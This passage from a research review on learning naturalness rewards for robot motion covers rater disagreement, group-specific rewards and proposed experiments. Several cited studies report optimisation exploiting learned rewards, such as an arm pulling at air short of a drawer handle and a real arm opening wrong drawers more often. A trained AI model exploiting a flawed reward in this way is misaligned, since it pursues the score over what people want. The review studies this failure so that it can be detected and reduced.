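Judgements may also depend on how the robot looks and on the viewer's history with it. *Human-like motion of a humanoid in a shadowing task* cites earlier findings that a human-like body leads people to expect human-like behaviour. It also proposes that a robot's motion may seem more or less human-like depending on whether the viewer and the robot have previously imitated each other. If so, the same person could give the same movement different rewards before and after such imitation. Li and colleagues avoided the effect of appearance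 by hiding the robots' bodies, but people can see the body of a robot at work.

### Whose judgement?

An average rating can hide disagreement. In the Motion Turing Test, Li and colleagues removed five of the 30 raters because their scores differed too much from the average. The supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* reports that the remaining 25 had an average rank correlation of only 0.55 with the group's scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering of clips. Their scores typically differed from the average by about one point out of five. Removing the five raters was sensible if they were careless, but if they had a different idea of human motion, it makes the standard look more widely shared than it is. The raters were also all students or researchers aged 20 to 30.

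Some disagreement may come from how the question is worded. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024), a paper on evaluating generated gestures, notes that researchers use "naturalness", "realism", "lifelikeness" and "quality" interchangeably, including in their instructions to raters. But a viewer could reasonably call a zombie's shuffle realistic and not natural.

When people really do prefer different motions, averaging their preferences into one reward can leave a robot following only the majority. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer a gentle reach and 30 per cent a brisk one. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives the gentle reach a reward about 0.85 higher, and a robot that maximises this reward will always reach gently. The minority's choices reduce the difference in reward but don't change what the robot does.

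In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose learning a few rewards, each for a group of people with similar preferences. Each person labels some clips as good or bad. The program then alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting a reward to each group. For example, if one group's reward gives a person's three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.504. If another group's reward gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the product is 0.06. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the person belongs to the first with a probability of 0.89. People outside a group have a small influence on its reward, so that the reward for a small group does not overfit.

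In simulated locomotion with sparse and noisy answers, training one policy per group served the population better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each person. It also leaves a manufacturer fewer policies to check than if every customer had their own. The tests used modelled users, so they show that the method can find groups but not how many groups exist among real people. Kim and colleagues do not ask why preferences differ. One possible reason is that people themselves move differently. If so, recordings of a person's movement would help predict their preferences.

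### The same people moving and judging

An experiment could test this by having the same people move and judge motion under a load for which the candidate criteria predict different movements, such as the mass on a rail from the previous section. Participants would slide the mass with and without the spring until their movements settled. With the spring, the half-time position is 0.32 m for someone who minimises squared force and 0.50 m for someone who minimises squared acceleration. The researchers would then show participants clips of the mass moving with a range of half-time positions, with the spring clearly visible, and ask which looks most natural.

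| If people judge by | Choice of someone who moves through 0.32 m | Choice of someone who moves through 0.50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Their own cost, allowing for the spring | 0.32 m | 0.50 m |
| Visible smoothness | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| What they have seen others do | The same for both | The same for both |

Without the spring, both costs predict 0.50 m, so clips of the unloaded mass would provide a baseline for each person.

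Practice would make participants familiar with how their own movements look, which could produce the result in the first row even if cost had no effect. The researchers could hide the mass during practice and recruit a second group who only watch recordings of the first group. If the watchers' choices shift towards 0.32 m as much as the movers' do, visual experience is enough to explain the change.

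The experiment would fail if people kept their old movement despite the spring, as they did in Kistemaker's force fields. Walking in the motorised knee braces that Selinger used would be safer, because people wearing them shifted their step rate within minutes. Before and after adapting to the brace, each participant could judge clips of a walker wearing the same one. If participants judge by the criteria that shape their own walking, the step rate that looks most natural to them should shift in the same direction as their own.

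## What the movement findings predict for learned robot rewards

The human findings suggest five ways a learned naturalness reward could fail, but only experiments on robots can show whether these failures happen. Most of the relevant robot experiments so far have measured task success, which is easier to score than naturalness.

### Rewards that fit the same data will disagree about unusual motions

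Costs or rewards that fit the same data can still differ outside it, so reward models that fit the same preferences equally well should disagree most about unusual motions.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) give indirect evidence from a simulated robot arm whose task was to open a drawer. They trained two kinds of reward model on the same 500 comparisons from a simulated judge. One model took the robot's state as input and the other took camera images. On comparisons left out of training, the state model was correct 88 per cent of the time and the image model 87 per cent. But when a planner searched hard for actions with high scores, the arm opened the drawer in 11 of 20 attempts with the state model and in 1 of 10 with the image model.

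The 88 per cent is also a poor measure of how well the first model ranked the actions the planner was considering. Its scores for those actions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. If the scores and the true rewards both follow bell curves, a model with correlation ρ orders a share ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly. For 0.07 that is 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

Disagreement between models may still be a poor guide to their error. Bakshi and Bose also trained five copies of each model from different random starting points, and the spread of their scores understated the real error by a factor of up to 2.8. The copies had learned from the same labels and shared many mistakes.

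To test the prediction, researchers could train several kinds of model to the same accuracy and count how often two of them rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. This count works even though each model's scores have their own zero point and scale. The prediction fails if the models disagree no more often about unusual clips than about ordinary ones that people find equally hard to judge.

### Loads, speeds and contacts will cause trouble before new targets do

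Moving a target slightly leaves the relation between force and motion mostly unchanged, so cost functions that predicted similar movements before will usually still do so. Adding a load changes that relation, as the spring did for the mass on the rail. A naturalness reward should therefore fail sooner when the load, speed or contact changes than when only the target moves.

A change in load can make a trained robot fall. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a policy for a simulated humanoid 1.91 m tall with its arms in a fixed position, then held one arm out sideways. The robot's tilt grew fourfold within two seconds and it fell, because the arm added weight to a hip joint that was already carrying the most load. This was a failure of the policy, which can happen even if the reward is still right. Testing the reward means training a new policy with the old reward under the new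 load.

Such changes can also happen while the robot's job stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues list wear, sensor drift and maintenance among the things that alter a humanoid's body after deployment.

The contrast with new targets may be weak, because a target beyond arm's length makes a robot lean or take a step, which also changes its loads and contacts. A reward trained on clips with many loads might also work well for a new load. The running and jumping experiments that left out motion priors did not establish whether the priors would have done harm.

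To test the prediction fairly, researchers would first train a reward on people's choices between clips of a robot reaching at an ordinary speed with an empty hand. They would then use that reward to train new policies for new targets, for a 3 kg load, for reaches in half the time and for reaches made while leaning on a table. If new judges agree with the reward as often in the last three conditions as for new targets, the prediction is wrong. In all four conditions, the new motions should differ from the original clips by similar amounts in joint angles and speeds. Otherwise, lower agreement might show only that rewards do badly on unfamiliar motion.

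### Strong optimisation will find motions that score well and look wrong

Training pushes a robot away from the motions that people recorded or judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore stresses that a learned reward has to stay reliable on the motions that optimisation leads to, not only on those already labelled.

Bakshi and Bose show how the strength of the search affects the risk. Their planner tries N possible plans, scores them, and gives more weight to those with high scores. In the worst case,

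true gain = apparent gain − σs

Here σ is the spread of the model's errors across the plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights the plans. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best k of the N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

Suppose there are 256 plans, their scores follow a bell curve, and σ is a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. The best quarter of the plans score on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and s is 1.73, so the planner gains at least 0.92 standard deviations. The single best plan scores higher, about 2.8 above the mean, but s rises to 16, so the planner is no longer guaranteed a gain and could lose about 0.4.

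In the experiments, the planner started from a policy that imitated earlier behaviour. The table gives the true reward on four simulated tasks. The last column shows what a hard search achieved when it could use the true reward.

| Task and source of the comparisons | No search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
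| One-legged hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Sliding a plate, simulated judge | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Opening a drawer, simulated judge | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, one person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, for a model trained on 300 pairs of clips that one of the researchers compared without knowing their true rewards. The model was right on 97 per cent of held-out comparisons, the highest accuracy of any they trained, yet under hard search the arm never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. Instead, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

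The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 attempts when the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, but in none when they used only the pairs the person had decided, also in true order. If this holds for naturalness, keeping only the clear winners, as HY-Motion did, may discard comparisons that strong optimisation needs.

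A case on a physical robot comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. They trained an arm in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that judges camera images against a written instruction. They then made 120 attempts per condition on a real Franka arm:

| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened a wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on any reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
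| Learned reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's signal that the task is complete | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The learned reward would have seemed to work to anyone who looked only at the success rate. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores no higher than success. The same could happen with naturalness. Suppose that 10 per cent of a robot's walks look natural, 10 per cent are showy stamping and 80 per cent are shuffles, and that a reward model scores them 2, 2 and 0. A common form of training multiplies each frequency by e raised to the score, then rescales the results to total 100 per cent. Natural walks and stamping both roughly triple, to 32 per cent each, and shuffles fall to 35 per cent.

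The evidence of reward exploitation in motion generation is weaker than it first appears. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tuned generators to raise a score for how well a motion matches its written description. Its failure cases include a figure that repeatedly lifts its foot. But when five people rated the motion for each of 100 descriptions, they preferred the tuned generator, and the researchers found no sign of exploitation.

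Tan and colleagues' later paper on MotionRFT reports that tuning on this single score increased a measure of jitter from 0.0101 to 0.0127, while tuning on several scores reduced it to 0.0085. The paper treats the increase as a fault, but recorded human motion has a jitter of 0.0219 on the same measure, so the increase brought the generator's jitter closer to that of real people.

*PhysMoDPO* gives a clearer example of an incomplete reward. Its tracking reward is higher when a simulated body can follow the generated motion closely, and a figure that hardly moves is easy to follow. *PhysMoDPO* reports that this reward on its own favoured overly conservative motion. It still improved the generator greatly, lowering the FID, which measures distance from recorded motion, from 5.82 before tuning to 1.61. The FID fell further, to 1.17, with added rewards for reaching requested positions, keeping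 the feet from sliding and matching the text.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports a parallel in video editing, where tuning a model on a learned reward removed 61 per cent of the movement from its videos while improving a measure of how well they matched the instructions.

A learned reward can also favour abrupt motion. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) used four vision-language models, which interpret images and text, to score clips of a simulated humanoid for aesthetic quality. All four tended to give higher scores to clips with more joint acceleration, with an average correlation of 0.66. A policy trained with such a score and no smoothness correction had 136 per cent more joint acceleration. That increase is hard to interpret, because the researchers updated the score only once every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to the reward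 at every step in between. The score therefore could not reward a jerky stride directly and could only change how much reward the policy gained by staying upright. The link between the models' scores and joint acceleration is better supported, though newer models may score clips differently.

Engineers cannot rely on a single added penalty to correct every reward, because one reward can make a robot move too little and another can make it move too violently. A penalty on jerk would reduce the violent motion, but it would make the robot that already moves too little move even less.

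Strong optimisation does not always do harm. On a window-opening task, Bakshi and Bose's planner did better with a hard search than with none, however few labels the model had. On the drawer task, hard search scored 834 instead of 504 when they used half of the 500 comparisons on movements the planner itself had produced. To test the prediction directly for naturalness, researchers could save a robot's policy at several stages of training and show clips from each stage to new judges. The prediction is wrong if the judges keep preferring later clips for as long as the reward rises.

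### Legibility will help only observers who expect what the cost assumes

If the robot's model of what an observer expects is wrong, a motion meant to be legible can be useless or misleading.

In the example of the red and blue cups, an observer who expects short paths takes a swing to the right as a sign that the arm is reaching for the blue cup. Suppose a second observer has worked beside an arm that swings right in 30 per cent of its reaches for the blue cup and 60 per cent of its reaches for the red one, perhaps to clear an obstacle. If this observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the swing lowers their belief that the arm is reaching for the blue cup from 50 to 33 per cent.

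There is little evidence from robots on this point. In the hallway study, signalling a destination did no better than signalling nothing, which fits the prediction, but the pedestrians already knew the robot's destination. People may also learn a robot's habits so quickly that a wrong model of their first expectations hardly matters.

A robot could instead estimate what people expect from when they step in to correct it. Wang and Fitzgerald tested the assumption that a person's opinion of the movement falls steadily until they intervene, and another in which it rises to a peak, which the program has to find, and then drops. Someone who regularly steps in during an outward swing probably thinks the swing is a mistake. However, people also step in when nothing is wrong, so this evidence would be noisy.

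An online experiment could test the prediction by first teaching people what to expect. Half would watch an arm that always takes short paths, and the other half an arm that swings wide for every cup. Everyone would then see the first half of a new reach, either direct or made legible for an observer who expects short paths, and guess which cup the arm is reaching for. The legible reach should help the people who watched short paths much more than the others. If it helps everyone equally, the prediction is wrong. To detect a 15-point difference in how much it helps, the experiment would need about 320 people in each of its four groups, with one guess each.

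### Rewards learned from human bodies will misjudge other bodies

Many of the quantities that movement might minimize, such as torque and energy, depend on the body that moves. A muscle uses energy to hold a shopping bag still, whereas a motor with a self-locking gear can hold it without using any. A freely swinging leg behaves roughly like a pendulum, whose period grows with the square root of its length, so a 0.6 m leg completes a swing in about 18 per cent less time than a 0.9 m leg. A reward for human step timing would therefore make a short robot swing its legs more slowly than they would swing freely.

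Bora describes a movement that a simulated humanoid could not perform because of how its mass was distributed. The humanoid was supposed to copy a reference leg lift, but in the lifted pose its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration, and none of them got the robot to stand on one leg. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees would bring the centre of mass to within 2 cm of where it had to be, and with this correction the robot could keep the lifted foot off the ground just by following the reference. However, Bora had designed the leg lift by hand, and expects movements recorded from people to be easier for a humanoid to carry out.

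Fu and colleagues found that a smoothness correction that worked on one simulated humanoid did not help in another simulator or on the Unitree G1. Changing only the simulator's time step altered the measured joint acceleration almost fivefold, so the different body may not be the reason. The original benefit was also uncertain. It was 59.5 per cent in a single long run but 7.2 per cent, and not statistically significant, over three shorter ones.

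The best evidence against the prediction comes from *PhysMoDPO*, which tuned a motion generator on a simulated human body, then adapted its motions to the G1 without further tuning. In simulation, the G1's average jerk fell from 315 to 142, and it also kept closer to the requested joint positions. Twenty people who compared videos of a real G1 favoured the tuned motions for smoothness and stability. But a controller trained specifically for the G1 turned the motions into motor commands, so the part of the system that deals with mass and motors was not carried over from humans. Jerk also fell much less, from 156 to 148, with a generator that had already learned to handle more varied instructions.

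For devices that assist people, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) proposes modeling what a person wants separately from what the device does. One model learns how much the person values outcomes such as saving energy, and another learns which outcomes each device setting produces. With a new device, only the second model should need retraining. The argument is sensible, but Park and Collins have so far tested the method only on simulated users.

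Researchers could test the prediction by doubling the mass of a robot's limbs and training two policies for it, one with the reward learned from people and the other with a reward learned from judgements of the heavy robot. The prediction fails if new judges like both policies equally and the first uses no more energy than the second.

### When someone misreads a robot

People near a robot have to guess where it will go next, and a wrong guess may take them into its path. If someone walks at 1.1 m/s towards the robot in the hallway study, which moved at up to 0.33 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by about 0.7 m in half a second. With a humanoid running towards them at 3 m/s, it shrinks by about 2 m in the same time. These distances are calculated from the speeds and don't measure how often people misread robots.

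A naturalness reward could make such mistakes more likely. People often turn their head or shoulders before they change direction, and a robot that moves like a person encourages onlookers to expect the same cue, even if its wheels, hips or cameras let it turn without warning. The drawer case suggests that onlookers may also step in late when an arm reaches smoothly for the wrong drawer, because it looks as if it is succeeding.

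Natural-looking motion may also lead people to trust a robot more than its abilities justify. Someone who sees a relaxed, human stride might assume that the robot has noticed them, can recover its balance and will stop if it touches them. A reward for natural motion measures none of these abilities. Findings that a human-like body leads people to expect human-like behaviour give this worry some indirect support. However, people who supervised a mostly competent robot arm corrected it sooner than they corrected a poor one, which does not look like complacency.

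Researchers could measure this kind of trust safely in virtual reality. Participants would share a room with two robots that make the same errors and need the same distance to stop, but only one would move naturally. If people stand closer to that one, or take longer to back away after its first mistake, then its natural movement has led them to trust it more than its record justifies.

### One evaluation for four of the predictions

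One experiment could test every prediction except the one about legibility. First, 120 people would each compare 50 pairs of clips of a simulated humanoid reaching, lifting and carrying. That gives 6,000 comparisons, as many as in *HumanTracker*, but from people with no training in robotics. They could answer "can't tell", and the researchers would keep those answers.

The researchers would then build five rewards:

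- a network that learns from the comparisons and reads the robot's joint angles and speeds
- a network that learns from the same comparisons and sees only video
- a motion prior trained on recordings of people
- a composite cost with weights inferred from those recordings
- a plain penalty on jerk, to show whether the human data add anything

Researchers would train policies with each reward in six conditions: the original tasks, new targets, a 3 kg load, double speed, leaning on a table, and limbs of twice the mass. They would train ten policies for each combination of reward and condition, each from a different starting point, so that one odd result would not decide the outcome.

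New judges would see two clips from the same policy, one from early in the optimisation and one from late, and pick the more natural one. The robot must complete the task in both clips, or judges will choose the one where it succeeded. The reward scores the late clip higher, so the share of judges who also choose it measures their agreement with the reward.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
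|---|---|
| Rewards that fit the same data disagree about unusual motions | The two networks order unusual clips as consistently as ordinary ones |
| Loads, speeds and contacts cause trouble first | Judges choose the late clip as often in those conditions as for new targets |
| Strong optimisation finds motions that look wrong | Judges still prefer the late clip after the longest training |
| Rewards from human bodies misjudge other bodies | Judges choose the late clip as often for heavy limbs as for normal ones |

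Distinguishing 85 per cent agreement from 75 per cent by the usual statistical standards takes about 250 decided answers in each condition. Bakshi and Bose's judges could not decide on 13 to 18 per cent of ordinary pairs, so 300 answers would be a reasonable target. Five rewards in six conditions then need 9,000 answers, or 40 from each of 225 people. If the ten policies in a condition vary widely, adding policies would help more than adding judges.

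The judges should be people other than those whose choices trained the rewards, because a judge who shares the model's errors cannot reveal them. Bakshi and Bose tried a safeguard that limits the planner's search if the reward model often disagrees with a person's rankings of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. When the person who had labelled the training data did the ranking, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 attempts. With another person's rankings, it succeeded in all 10.

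The mix of easy and hard pairs also matters, because a reward can look accurate when most of the pairs are easy. Park and Collins sort their test pairs into four bands by the true difference in reward and give each band equal weight. Nobody knows the true difference in naturalness, but pairs could be sorted by how evenly a small pilot group splits on them.

A simulation can miss faults that appear on a real humanoid, so the last step is to repeat part of the experiment on hardware. With 120 attempts per condition, Luo and colleagues could measure the difference between two rewards to within about 10 percentage points. That was enough to detect a large rise in wrong-drawer errors, but it would miss a slight loss of naturalness. The hardware tests should therefore begin with the conditions in which the simulated robots looked worst.
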